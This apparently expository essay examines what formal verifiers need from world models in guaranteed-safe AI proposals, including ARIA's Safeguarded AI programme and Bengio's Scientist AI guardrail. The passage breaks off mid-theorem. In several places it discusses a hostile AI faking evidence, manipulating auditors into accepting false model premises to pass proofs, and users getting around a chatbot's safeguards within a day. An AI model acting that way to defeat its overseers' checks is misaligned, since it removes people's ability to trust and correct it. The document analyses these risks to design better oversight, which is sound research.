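# What a Formal Verifier Requires from the Form of a World Model

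## World models, specifications and verifiers

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals in which an AI system may act only with a mathematical guarantee that its actions are unlikely enough to cause harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and gave it a common structure with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change the world. A safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often a ceiling on the probability of some harmful event. A verifier is a procedure that computes or bounds how well the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The AI system's proposed outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them, and the system itself can remain a black box.

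The argument for combining a world model, a specification and a verifier starts from the limits of testing, which can find failures but cannot rule them out. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for several months and whose safety precautions users got around within a day of its release. A proof could rule out failures, but a proof about harm needs a world model. Without one, a verifier can check only relations between a system's inputs and its outputs, for instance that a program never returns a negative number. Harm depends on what those outputs lead to in a place such as a warehouse or a hospital, so the proof has to include some description of what happens there.

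Producing that description is the hard part. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area but acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that are both predictive and formally analysable. Dalrymple and colleagues, writing for a coalition of existing research programmes, left the form of the model open. Engineers might write the model by hand, a language model might write it as a program, or a neural network might learn it from data. This openness suits a position paper but makes the verifier harder to build, because what a verifier can prove depends heavily on the model's form.

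### A cart in a warehouse

A self-driving cart carries goods around a warehouse where people also walk. A very small world model of it has three states: the cart is clear, near a person, or in collision. At each time step, the state changes with these probabilities.

| From | To clear | To near | To collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Near | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Collision | 0 | 0 | 1 |

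By convention, the collision state in the last row leads only to itself, because a collision ends the run. The specification sets an upper bound on the probability that a cart which starts out clear will collide within three steps.

The verifier has only the information in that table. The table has no separate entry for a wet floor or for someone stepping out from behind a shelf, so it accounts for them only to the extent that the 0.02 and the 0.1 do. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate them conservatively.

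### The formal definition

An appendix to the paper restates the definition in symbols. Let $S$ be the set of world states, $A$ the set of actions and $O$ the set of observations. Write $\Delta(X)$ for the probability distributions over a set $X$, and $\mathcal{P}(X)$ for the subsets of $X$. Then:

- A policy, which stands for the AI system, is a function $\pi : (O \times A)^* \times O \to \Delta(A)$. It takes the history of observations and actions and returns a distribution over the next action.
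- A world model is a function $m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$. It takes a state and an action and returns a set of distributions over the next observation and state.
- A safety specification is a function $\psi : \Pi \times M \to [0,1]$, where $\Pi$ and $M$ are the sets of all policies and all world models. It assigns one number to each pair of policy and model.
- A verifier is a procedure that takes a policy and a model and returns a set of values between 0 and 1, as its exact or estimated answer for $\psi(\pi, m)$. In symbols, $V_\psi : \Pi \times M \to \mathcal{P}([0,1])$.

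A guaranteed safe AI system is then a tuple $\langle \pi, m, \psi, V_\psi \rangle$ for which $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ lies in some permissible set.

The world model returns a set of distributions because a single distribution may be more precise than the evidence supports. In the cart's table, the only action is "carry on", and each state yields exactly one distribution. But suppose the warehouse's records show only that the chance of going from near to collision is between 0.05 and 0.15. The model can then return every distribution in that range. Such a convex set of distributions is called a credal set. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to allow for Knightian uncertainty, to which nobody can attach a probability, and they suggest treating human behaviour in a similar way. The model lists a class of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to validate the specification for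 every one of them. The drawback is that the worst member of the set determines the result, however implausible it is.

For the cart, $\psi(\pi, m)$ is the probability of a collision within three steps. If the model returns sets, that probability becomes a range, and the specification must reduce it to one number. The cautious choice is the largest value, though the definition does not require it. Specifications can be much more complex. The paper mentions probabilistic computation tree logic, a language for statements about how likely a system is to do something over time, and linear inequalities on the probabilities of reaching given states. The ceiling on the cart's collision probability is about the simplest such inequality.

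The verifier also returns a set. The definition says "computes or estimates" and does not require the set to contain the true value, though the natural reading is an interval that does. On that reading, an exact calculation gives a single point and a less demanding one gives an interval, and the gate can open if the whole interval lies below the ceiling. A footnote also allows verifiers that never halt and instead produce a sequence of ever more accurate estimates. (As printed, the footnote requires each set in the sequence to lie inside all the later ones, which would make the sets grow with time. Presumably the inclusion should run the other way.) Even with that corrected, the intervals can shrink toward a wrong number, so whether the verifier can be trusted is a separate question.

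### Soundness, completeness and tractability

A sound verifier never approves an unsafe system, a complete one always reaches a verdict, and a tractable one finishes within a practical compute budget.

The first two notions are defined precisely in the literature on checking neural networks. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) considers solvers that return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A solver is sound if the property holds whenever the answer is "holds". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and never returns "violated" by mistake. The paper also defines termination, which means that the solver stops after finitely many steps. This is much weaker than tractability, since a calculation that takes ten thousand years also terminates. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) instead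 counts a false counterexample as a failure of soundness. Under either definition, the two kinds of error have very different consequences for a safety gate, because wrongly stopping the cart delays a delivery, while wrongly approving it may injure someone.

Any one of these properties is easy to achieve by itself. A verifier that answers "unknown" to every question is sound and instantaneous. One that approves everything always returns a verdict. Tracing every possible course of events through a finite model is sound and complete, but it may never finish in practice unless the model is small.

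Where the specification concerns a probability, a sound verifier produces a sound bound, a computed limit that the true value, relative to the model, never exceeds. *Sciduction* (2012) includes the same qualification in its definition, under which a sound verifier outputs "YES" only if the system, combined with a model of its environment, satisfies the specification. If the real chance of going from near to collision is 0.3 and the cart's table gives a different figure, even a flawless proof from the table does not establish the bound for the real warehouse. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple correction for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, then a specification proved relative to the model should hold in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is 99.7% over three steps but only about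 37% over a thousand, and improving the verifier changes neither figure.

The form of the model affects soundness because the proof must be about the exact model people will rely on. Verifiers of neural networks usually analyse a network that computes with full precision, but the deployed network rounds its numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses this difference to make every sound verifier known to its authors give wrong results. A world model that is a neural network has the same problem.

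Completeness depends on whether the verifier's logic can express the model's equations. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses linear real arithmetic, whose formulas contain only sums, multiples by constants and comparisons. If every function in the model can be written this way, a failed proof comes with a genuine counterexample. The book gives the example of the claim that $f(x) = x$ returns at least 1 for every $x$ within 0.1 of 1, which $x = 0.99$ refutes. Networks built from rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero, can be expressed in this logic. The verifier has to approximate an exponential function, however, so an apparent counterexample may be an artefact of the approximation.

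Tractability depends mostly on the model's size. The cart's three states need nine numbers. A model that tracked ten people, each in one of a hundred floor cells, would have $10^{20}$ arrangements of people even without the cart, and no computer could store the table. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract state space can make verification easier but may make predictions less accurate.

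Verifiers often gain speed by giving up completeness while keeping soundness, usually through over-approximation. Instead of the exact reachable set (all the states or outputs the system can get to from its starting points), the verifier computes a simpler set that contains it. If the larger set is safe, the exact one is too. If the larger set extends into the unsafe region, Liu and colleagues point out, the property may still hold. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the outputs of neural networks, describes the result as a "don't know" state, in which a true property goes unproved because the bounds are too loose. In the cart example, a verifier that rounds the 0.1 up to 0.2 still produces a sound bound on the three-step collision probability, but the bound may now exceed the ceiling and keep an acceptable cart out of use. Rounding down to 0.05 would keep the cart in use, but the bound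 would no longer be guaranteed to hold.

### Levels of verification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of their guarantees. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, from ad hoc trials up to white-box fuzzing, in which a tool monitors the system's internal states and generates inputs meant to provoke failures. Mathematical guarantees begin at level 6 with asymptotically convergent probabilistic inference, which would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 7 combines this with fuzzing, so that the search reaches the most likely failures early. Level 8 adds a formula for how much of the state space the procedure has covered at a given time, so that users can stop after a finite run and know how much remains. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be a proof that the probability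 is zero. Level 10 also requires that humans can read and check the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that level 9 suffices for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that no human could follow.

The practical difference between level 6 and the levels above 7 is whether we know when to stop simulating. Suppose a level 6 verifier simulates the cart for three steps, a hundred times, and reports the share of runs that end in a collision. There may well be no collisions, in which case the estimate is zero and falls below any ceiling. The estimate will converge to the true probability as the runs accumulate, but we can't tell from this whether a hundred runs are enough or a hundred million are needed. A verifier with finite-time bounds would attach a margin of error to the estimate after the hundredth run. A level 9 verifier would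 compute an upper bound on the collision probability directly from the table.

The paper's main definition accepts an asymptotic guarantee alongside proof certificates and probabilistic bounds, so a level 6 verifier is enough to qualify a system as guaranteed safe. Its discussion of verifiers, however, states that strong guarantees require level 8, 9 or 10. The two statements are compatible if "guaranteed safe" names a broad family and only some of its members offer strong guarantees, but most people will take "guaranteed" to mean the strong kind. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) openly describes the guarantees as "sometimes" probabilistic and only asymptotic. A gate that has to decide now, with finite computation, needs a number it can compare with the ceiling, and convergence in the limit does not supply one.

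### Neural posterior samplers

The looser wording allows the neural posterior sampler, a neural network trained to draw theories or answers with approximately their posterior probabilities. A theory $\tau$ is one complete candidate hypothesis about how the world produces the data, which for the cart would be one filled-in table. The posterior of a theory, given data $D$, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the data: $P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau)$. Turning these products into probabilities requires a sum over all theories, which is infeasible for any rich class of them, so *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes training a network to generate theories at roughly the right frequencies. If $q(\tau \mid D)$ is the network's distribution, the answer to a question is an average over its theories, $P(y \mid x, D)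 \approx \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}[P_\tau(y \mid x, D)]$. A sampler that drew the table above nine times in ten, and a table with 0.3 in place of 0.1 the rest of the time, would weight the two collision probabilities nine to one. Small samplers exist, such as the one in the thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), which approximates the posterior over whole Bayesian networks, graphs of variables together with the probabilities that link them. As of early 2025, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, researchers had tried such methods only on short theories in particular domains. In the newest version of the idea, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe a network that estimates the posterior probability of statements in natural language, either directly or by averaging over explanations that it samples.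 They accept that it will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution, so its answers to "the cart collides" and "the cart does not collide" need not sum to one.

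## The view that the model must be an explicit formal object

On one view, the world model should be an explicit formal object, written in a language with a precise mathematical meaning, so that people can read it and programs can reason about it. On this view, a network whose answers may contradict each other is the wrong foundation for a safety proof. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has the most detailed plan for building such models. David Dalrymple, who co-led *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Joar Skalse, launched the programme and was its first director.

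### The model as root of trust

A proof about the cart is only as reliable as the nine numbers in its table, and a proof checker cannot check those numbers against the warehouse. Dalrymple (2024) concludes in *Safeguarded AI* that if the model is to serve as a "root of trust" for certifying a system, teams of humans must audit it. The modelling language therefore has to be both understandable to people and "amenable to formal methods". An auditor can compare the table's 0.1 for the step from near to collision with the records of the cart's braking tests. If the model were a large neural network trained to predict warehouse scenes, the auditor would have no entry to look up, because the same assumption would lie somewhere among millions of weights.

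The requirement that programs be able to process the model comes from long experience with checking chips and software. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, require the system, its environment and the property to be written in formalisms for which an algorithm can efficiently answer the verifier's question. Jeannette Wing, in *Trustworthy AI* (2020), explains that engineers write down the environment model to make their assumptions explicit, so a critic who doubts the conclusion can see which assumptions to dispute.

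Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no world model. Level 1 is a black-box simulator trained on data. Level 2 is a learned generator of causal models, which can be tested by checking whether it assigns enough credence to models from the scientific literature. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models. At level 4, someone has proved that the models are sound abstractions of the laws of physics, meaning simplifications that leave out no possible behaviour. Level 5 has no world model because the specification must hold in every possible world. Dalrymple aimed at levels 2 to 4 for Safeguarded AI, so even that programme did not strictly require a full human audit.

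Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want the AI itself to be explicit too. They would use neural networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, then convert the results into ordinary code that carries a proof of its compliance. They propose this because they consider the inner workings of language models "far too messy" to verify easily. They expect no loss of performance, because they think the advantage of neural networks lies in learning and disappears once training has found a good algorithm.

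They insist on proof because a hostile AI can fake evidence and manipulate beliefs but cannot prove a falsehood. They also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms is provable from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have some violation, which a powerful adversary may find. This argument works only if "proof" includes proofs far too long for anyone to write out, so a failed search for a proof does not show that a violation exists.

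### Requirements for a modelling language

Scientists and engineers already write formal models of aircraft, epidemics and particle collisions, but each field has its own notation. A proof may need several of these models at once, as in Dalrymple's example of a lockdown that changes the demand on a power grid. In April 2024 ARIA therefore invited researchers to work on a common language, a project labelled TA1.1, with up to £3.5 million for the first year. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), describes the intended result as a dissertation-length definition of one or more languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proofs. Dalrymple did not want the language to include a fixed list of the kinds of things in the world, because earlier AI researchers had tried to hard-code such knowledge and failed. The language would supply a framework and leave the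 content open, much as differential equations can describe either pressures or prices.

The basic requirement is a formal semantics, a rule that assigns a definite mathematical object to every well-formed expression. The cart's table has one because it fixes a set of states and the probability of every move between them, while the sentence "the cart rarely hits anyone" has none. Dalrymple wanted the semantics to cover far more than finite tables. His only restriction on the state space would be that countably many compact pieces cover it, as the intervals from $-n$ to $n$ cover the number line.

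World models should also be able to combine three kinds of uncertainty. Stochasticity is chance with a stated probability, such as the cart's 0.02. Nondeterminism expresses Knightian uncertainty by listing what may happen without giving probabilities. Partiality means the model may return no outcome, perhaps because a computation inside it never finishes. The probabilities of the outcomes then add up to less than one.

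Dalrymple keeps nondeterminism rather than putting a probability on everything because many spaces of possibilities have no natural probability measure, or even a natural notion of "uniform". Suppose we know only that a person crossing the aisle walks at between 1 and 2 metres per second. If every speed in that range is equally likely, the chance that they walk faster than 1.5 metres per second is one half. It is just as reasonable to assume that every time per metre between 0.5 and 1 second is equally likely, but then the chance is one third. Using either figure would add information to the model that nobody has.

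ARIA calls credal sets "an elegant baseline" for combining probability with nondeterminism. A known distribution is a credal set with one member. A forklift driver who may turn left or right, with no known tendency, is represented by the set of all distributions that give "left" some probability $q$ between 0 and 1. Credal sets are convex, which means that they contain every weighted average of any two of their members. Including these averages doesn't make the worst case worse, because the probability of an event at the next step is linear in the distribution and so is largest at a corner of the set. For the driver, a verifier needs to check only $q = 0$ and $q = 1$. ARIA credits Wing with the idea of describing a system by a class of probabilistic models.

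A modeller who uses credal sets still has to decide whether an unknown quantity stays fixed. In the formal definition of a world model, each state-action pair has its own credal set, and the distribution chosen from that set can differ between visits. If the unknown quantity is the quality of a particular brake, the verifier will also cover cases where that quality changes each time someone comes near. The resulting bound is still sound but may be looser than necessary.

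For building large models out of small ones, ARIA lists three kinds of composition:

- Alternative modes, with specified transitions between them. The warehouse might have one model for the day shift and another for the night shift.
- Systems that run side by side and must agree at an interface. The cart and an automatic door have to agree on whether the doorway is occupied.
- Input and output, where one model sets the parameters of another. A model of how wet the floor is could determine the cart's braking distance.

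Whether proofs about the parts also combine into a proof about the whole depends on further rules.

The language should also let people state and prove relations between models, such as that two models behave identically, that one contains all the behaviours of the other, or that their behaviours differ by no more than a stated amount. Such relations let a verifier work on a small model and carry the result over to a detailed one.

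The central claims to be proved have the form "if condition $A$ holds at time $t_0$, then the probability of $B$ at time $t_1$ lies within a certain range." ARIA wants the language to support at least two kinds of certificate for such claims and to allow for others. The candidates include logical derivations from automatic solvers, trees that split a problem into cases with a bound for each, algebraic identities showing that one region lies inside another, and the barrier functions and supermartingales that control engineers use to show that a system stays safe.

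ARIA's last requirement is version control. If the warehouse fits new tyres to the cart, someone edits the braking model, the change carries through to every larger model that contains it, and only the affected parts of the proof have to be redone. Without version control, each small correction would invalidate the entire proof, and the warehouse would have to either stop the cart or rely on an out-of-date model.

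### Representable but not verifiable

ARIA's list of things the language might represent ranges from Petri nets, diagrams of how tokens move through a process, to stochastic games. It also includes autoregressive language models, which write text piece by piece, and score-based generative models, such as the diffusion models that generate images. One reason to list these, even though the programme aims for auditable models, is that the system under verification may itself contain neural networks, and the specification has to refer to them. Dalrymple sees no theoretical difficulty in this, since a neural network is "semantically just" a continuous function.

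A precise meaning does not make a model verifiable, however. As a probabilistic program, a language model is simple: compute a distribution over the next token, draw one, append it and repeat. The probability of a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is exactly

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The probability that the text has some unsafe property is the sum of this product over all texts with that property. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens, so no verifier can check them one by one. It would need a faster way to compute the sum, and the definition does not guarantee that one exists. The formula does not help the auditor either, because any assumptions about warehouses are still encoded in the network's weights.

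ARIA says it is "more concerned with description length than computational complexity". That is a reasonable priority for people who have to write, store and read models, but it does not guarantee that an algorithm can answer the verifier's question efficiently, as Seshia and colleagues require.

The call does take a step toward that condition by aiming to handle a network of $10^8$ parameters without treating it as a black box. At four bytes per parameter, such a network takes up about 400 megabytes, which is easy to store, though leading language models are far larger. ARIA wants the language to expose the network's piecewise-affine structure. For any fixed choice of which rectified linear units pass their input on and which output zero, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, which is easy to analyse. But $k$ units allow up to $2^k$ such patterns. A verifier with access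 to this structure may be able to rule out many patterns at once, though too many may still remain to check.

### Finding proofs and checking them

Holders of this view would have a powerful AI search for the proofs and a small program check them. People could inspect the program and would not need to trust the AI. Dalrymple borrows the notion of a certifying algorithm, which returns its answer with enough extra information for a very simple program to check it. For example, an algorithm that reports that a 600-digit number is not prime can also supply two factors. Checking them takes one multiplication, even though finding them may take enormous effort.

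Formal proofs are also harder to find than to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line Python checker for the proof language Metamath that runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. They also expect AI to shorten the search by splitting proofs into separate subgoals. If there are $2^n$ candidates of length $n$, finding two separate proofs of length 20 means searching about two million candidates, whereas finding a single proof of length 40 means searching about a trillion. They would let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker, so that the checker rejects a false proof even if a hostile AI submits it.

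Such an AI would do better to attack the premises. If it could persuade the auditors to accept 0.01 in place of the cart's 0.1, it could submit a valid proof for an unsafe cart. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026 that as proofs become easier to produce, the need for trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She wants tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

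Dalrymple was not certain that AI could find full proofs for realistic systems, so he also considered a weaker certificate, the record of a run of a randomised algorithm whose estimates provably converge. The checker confirms that the record follows the algorithm and that its random numbers come from a public source. Without these checks, someone could repeat a simulation of the cart until a lucky run contained no collisions. Even if the record is valid, the estimate may still be wrong. Dalrymple later widened the programme to accept estimates with only asymptotic guarantees, provided that they involve adversarial training. He relaxed the requirements for the proof but still required an explicit model.

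### Modelling people and economies

Much of what matters for safety depends on people, and nobody knows how to write a model of them that is both readable and accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They say a highly accurate model of human behaviour would amount to an artificial general intelligence, and they accept that hand-written models may not be feasible for the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. Seshia and colleagues doubt that engineers could even list all the variables relevant to a car in rush-hour traffic.

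The main reply is to model people by sets of possible behaviours. With a statement such as "nobody in the aisle moves faster than 2 metres per second", nobody has to predict what any individual will do. An auditor can understand the statement and check it against camera footage, and a verifier can use it to calculate how slowly the cart must go. Choosing the set is difficult. If it includes people who throw themselves under the wheels, only a stationary cart can be proved safe. Seshia and colleagues warn that in open settings such broad models tend to produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. If the set leaves those people out, the proof holds only as long as nobody behaves that way.

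Seshia and colleagues suggest choosing assumptions the system can monitor while it runs. The cart could measure how fast nearby people are moving and stop as soon as someone starts running. This seems workable in a warehouse if the cart notices in time. It is much harder to think of a limit on what a financial market may do in a week that is both safe to assume and tight enough to prove anything useful.

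Dalrymple and colleagues also propose that language models draft the world models as probabilistic programs. This saves labour, and the drafts may be readable if the language model learned from code that people wrote. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the main challenge to be predictive accuracy. People would also still have to audit the drafts, and a model of a national economy might be too long for any team to check carefully.

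They have two more general replies. The first is that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That may be true, but the AI's predictions could come from a network that nobody can turn into an auditable program, and the dispute is over whether a verifier could use such a network. The second is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it does not show that the assumptions people can defend will be strong enough for a useful system to pass verification.

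Dalrymple's criteria for early applications exclude the hardest cases. A suitable area should be scientifically well understood and not too sensitive to initial conditions, so that the main difficulty is that "there's just a lot of moving parts".

### The programme in 2026

ARIA has since narrowed the applications and put more money into the tools. The original plan reserved £18 million for a single organisation that would train AI systems to write models and find proofs. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained that the agency had stopped selecting an organisation for this work. Frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and he now thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help. According to Ammann, the £18 million went to the tools instead. Ammann also says that ARIA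 changed course partly because an international agreement to use powerful AI only behind verified gates had become less likely.

The modelling language remains unfinished. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project page lists 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed, and still describes the dissertation-length definition as the "intended output". In May 2026 Ammann wrote that the programme aims to deliver the definition before it ends in late 2027. Some working models exist in particular fields. ARIA's 2026 programme overview, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that one team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of their processes.

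The first applications will now be in cybersecurity, and ARIA has dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems, although existing projects continue. Explicit models have their best record in software. Ammann cites a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in which testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter, and formally verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood them. The environment in such work is largely a processor and a programming language, which people designed and documented, so success there would be little evidence that anyone can write an adequate model of a hospital. Ammann hopes to reach physical systems as the tools mature, but suggests that in fields such as climate science, epidemiology and macroeconomics the target of verification may have to move "from correctness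 to consistency". A proof of consistency would show that the parts of an epidemic model do not contradict each other, which is a much weaker result than a bound on the harm a policy might do.

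## A learned predictor that approximates a Bayesian posterior

Nobody has written an adequate formal model of a hospital or an economy, but people have written an enormous amount about both. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, propose a Scientist AI that would learn from this writing. It would estimate the probability of almost any statement about the world, including that a particular action will cause harm. A gate could then compare the estimate with a ceiling, without anyone filling in the cart's table by hand.

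### The case for a posterior

The obvious attraction of a learned predictor is how much of the world it can cover. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist AI* that language models have learned a great deal about how the world works from text full of contradictions. That text includes accident reports, repair manuals and medical papers, far more than any team of auditors could turn into equations.

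The second attraction of a posterior is that it keeps weight on every theory that fits the data equally well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* considers two equally good explanations, only one of which predicts that an action is harmful. Ordinary training rewards a network for making the observed data probable, so a network that puts all its weight on the harmless explanation scores as well as one that splits its weight between the two. A posterior gives each explanation half the weight, so its estimate includes the possible harm. Likewise, if an action is dangerous under one plausible reading of an ambiguous safety instruction, the posterior still gives that reading weight.

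A posterior also helps when the worst of a set of possible behaviours would otherwise decide the result, because it weights each behaviour by its probability. People throwing themselves under the wheels can get the small weight that the warehouse's records support. Dalrymple objected that putting a probability on everything adds information nobody has. Bengio's proposal addresses this with a prior that favours short theories. If the prior halves with every extra bit of description, a theory ten bits longer than its rival has to make the data about a thousand times more probable to reach the same posterior probability. A theory's length depends on the language used to describe it, however, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* leaves open both how to choose a language and whether the Bayesian formalism is neutral enough between theories. With plenty of data, the choice of language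 usually has little effect. But there may be very little data on rare harms, and the posterior then depends heavily on the prior.

Finally, a theory is often much simpler than the calculations needed to use it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but strong play takes a large network, which can train on games generated from the rules. Learned theories could similarly generate unlimited practice examples for the network that answers questions. That network's accuracy would then depend more on computing power than on the supply of real data. With more computation, its answers should approach one well-defined quantity, the posterior, whereas a network that imitates text approaches, at best, what people would have written.

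### Training a network to sample theories

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a score called the reward. Setting the reward to the prior times the likelihood, $R(\tau) = P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau)$, trains it to sample theories from the posterior.

Construction starts from an empty state $s_0$. At each step the network makes an addition, such as one more entry in the cart's table, until the theory is complete. Its forward policy $P_F(s' \mid s)$ gives the probability of each possible addition. Since the same table can result from filling in the entries in different orders, there is also a backward policy $P_B(s \mid s')$, which gives a probability to each state that could have come just before. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, train the two policies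 and a single number $Z$ to satisfy one condition on every path $s_0 \to s_1 \to \dots \to s_n = \tau$:

$$Z \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1}) = R(\tau) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t).$$

The loss on a path is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, so it is zero exactly when they are equal. Computing it requires only the reward of one finished theory and the network's outputs, so training never needs the infeasible sum over all theories.

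If the loss is zero on every path, we can sum the condition over all paths that end in a particular theory $\tau$. The left side becomes $Z$ times the probability that the network produces $\tau$. The right side becomes $R(\tau)$, because a backward walk from $\tau$ has to reach the empty state by some path, so the backward probabilities add up to 1. The network therefore produces $\tau$ with probability $R(\tau)/Z$. These probabilities add up to 1 over all theories, so $Z$ is the sum of all the rewards, and $R(\tau)/Z$ is exactly the posterior.

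Suppose the cart's table has two unknown entries, which the network can fill in either order. One completed table has a reward of 0.006, and the rewards of all possible tables sum to 0.02. If the backward policy gives each order probability 0.5, the condition gives each order a forward probability of $0.5 \times 0.006 / 0.02 = 0.15$. The network then produces that table 30% of the time, which matches the table's share of the total reward.

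The proof requires zero loss on every path, including paths never sampled in training. Real training does not achieve this, and the shortfall is hard to measure. The reward may also be inexact, because it depends on the likelihood. For a small table, the likelihood is a simple product of entries, but a theory of a hospital leaves most details unstated, and its likelihood is an average over all their possible values. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that the question-answering network may have to estimate this average. Zero loss would then guarantee exact sampling from a distribution based on estimated likelihoods, which need not be the posterior. According to the paper, the estimates would probably favour theories that need less computation, such as chemistry over quantum mechanics for large molecules. That may be sensible for prediction, but a proof that assumes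 exact posterior weights would no longer apply.

### The 2026 design

The latest design gives probabilities of individual statements and uses complete theories only to define the posterior. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and colleagues, begins with a vast collection of Boolean variables, each named by a statement in natural language, mathematics or code. "The cart hits someone on 3 March" and "The foreman said hello" both name variables, but "Hello!" does not, because it is neither true nor false. These names lack the kind of formal semantics ARIA wants, so their meaning must come from how the network learns to use them.

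The training data must distinguish what happened from what somebody claimed. Measurements, program outputs and proved theorems enter as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a communication act with a source and a date, such as "the foreman wrote on 2 March that the brakes were fine". Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A standard language model would learn to repeat the claim, whereas a model trained on attributed statements would mainly learn about the people making it. Bengio and colleagues have so far specified what converting data into this form must achieve, but not an algorithm for doing it.

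The predictor takes a context $x$ and a statement $y$ and returns a number $Q(y \mid x)$. Its target is the posterior $P_n(y \mid x)$, obtained by conditioning a prior over causal models of the world on the $n$ items of data. The design requires a training objective that is zero only when $Q$ matches $P_n$ on every query. It also forbids any training signal that depends on what happens after the system releases a prediction, because such a signal could train the network to steer events.

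A learned explainer proposes latent statements that might bear on a query, and the predictor assigns them probabilities and averages over them. For a collision, the explainer might propose "the floor is wet". If the predictor gives that statement probability 0.2, and puts the chance of a collision at 0.01 on a wet floor and 0.001 on a dry one, the average is $0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.8 \times 0.001 = 0.0028$. When someone has made a relevant claim, the explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals. Given the foreman's note, for example, it must propose "the brakes were fine" as a statement that could be true or false.

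The explainer is allowed to propose misleading arguments because the predictor is supposed to judge them neutrally. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to pairing an untrusted prover with a trusted verifier, an arrangement that Tegmark and Omohundro also favour. But Tegmark and Omohundro's verifier is a proof checker, a short program that people can read, whereas the predictor that fills this role here is a large neural network.

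A guardrail uses the predictor to decide what to release. The designers choose a harmful event $H$. For each proposed output, in deployment context $c$, the guardrail computes how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{withhold}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the system withholds the output. The same test can screen the actions of a separate, untrusted agent.

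This criterion differs from a ceiling on the probability of harm. An output that raises the risk from 0.1% to 1% has a $\Delta$ of about 2.3, while one that raises it from 50% to 60% has a $\Delta$ of about 0.4. With $\alpha = 1$, the guardrail would block the first and allow the second, even though the second adds about eleven times as much probability of harm. The rule also assumes that withholding an output is the cautious choice, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. That assumption would be wrong if the output were a warning that someone is standing behind the cart.

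### The safety theorem

The main theorem of the 2026 paper concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, deploying it would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with a system that always withholds. The posterior $P_n$ is the judge of that increase. The theorem states that, at every training step,

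$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

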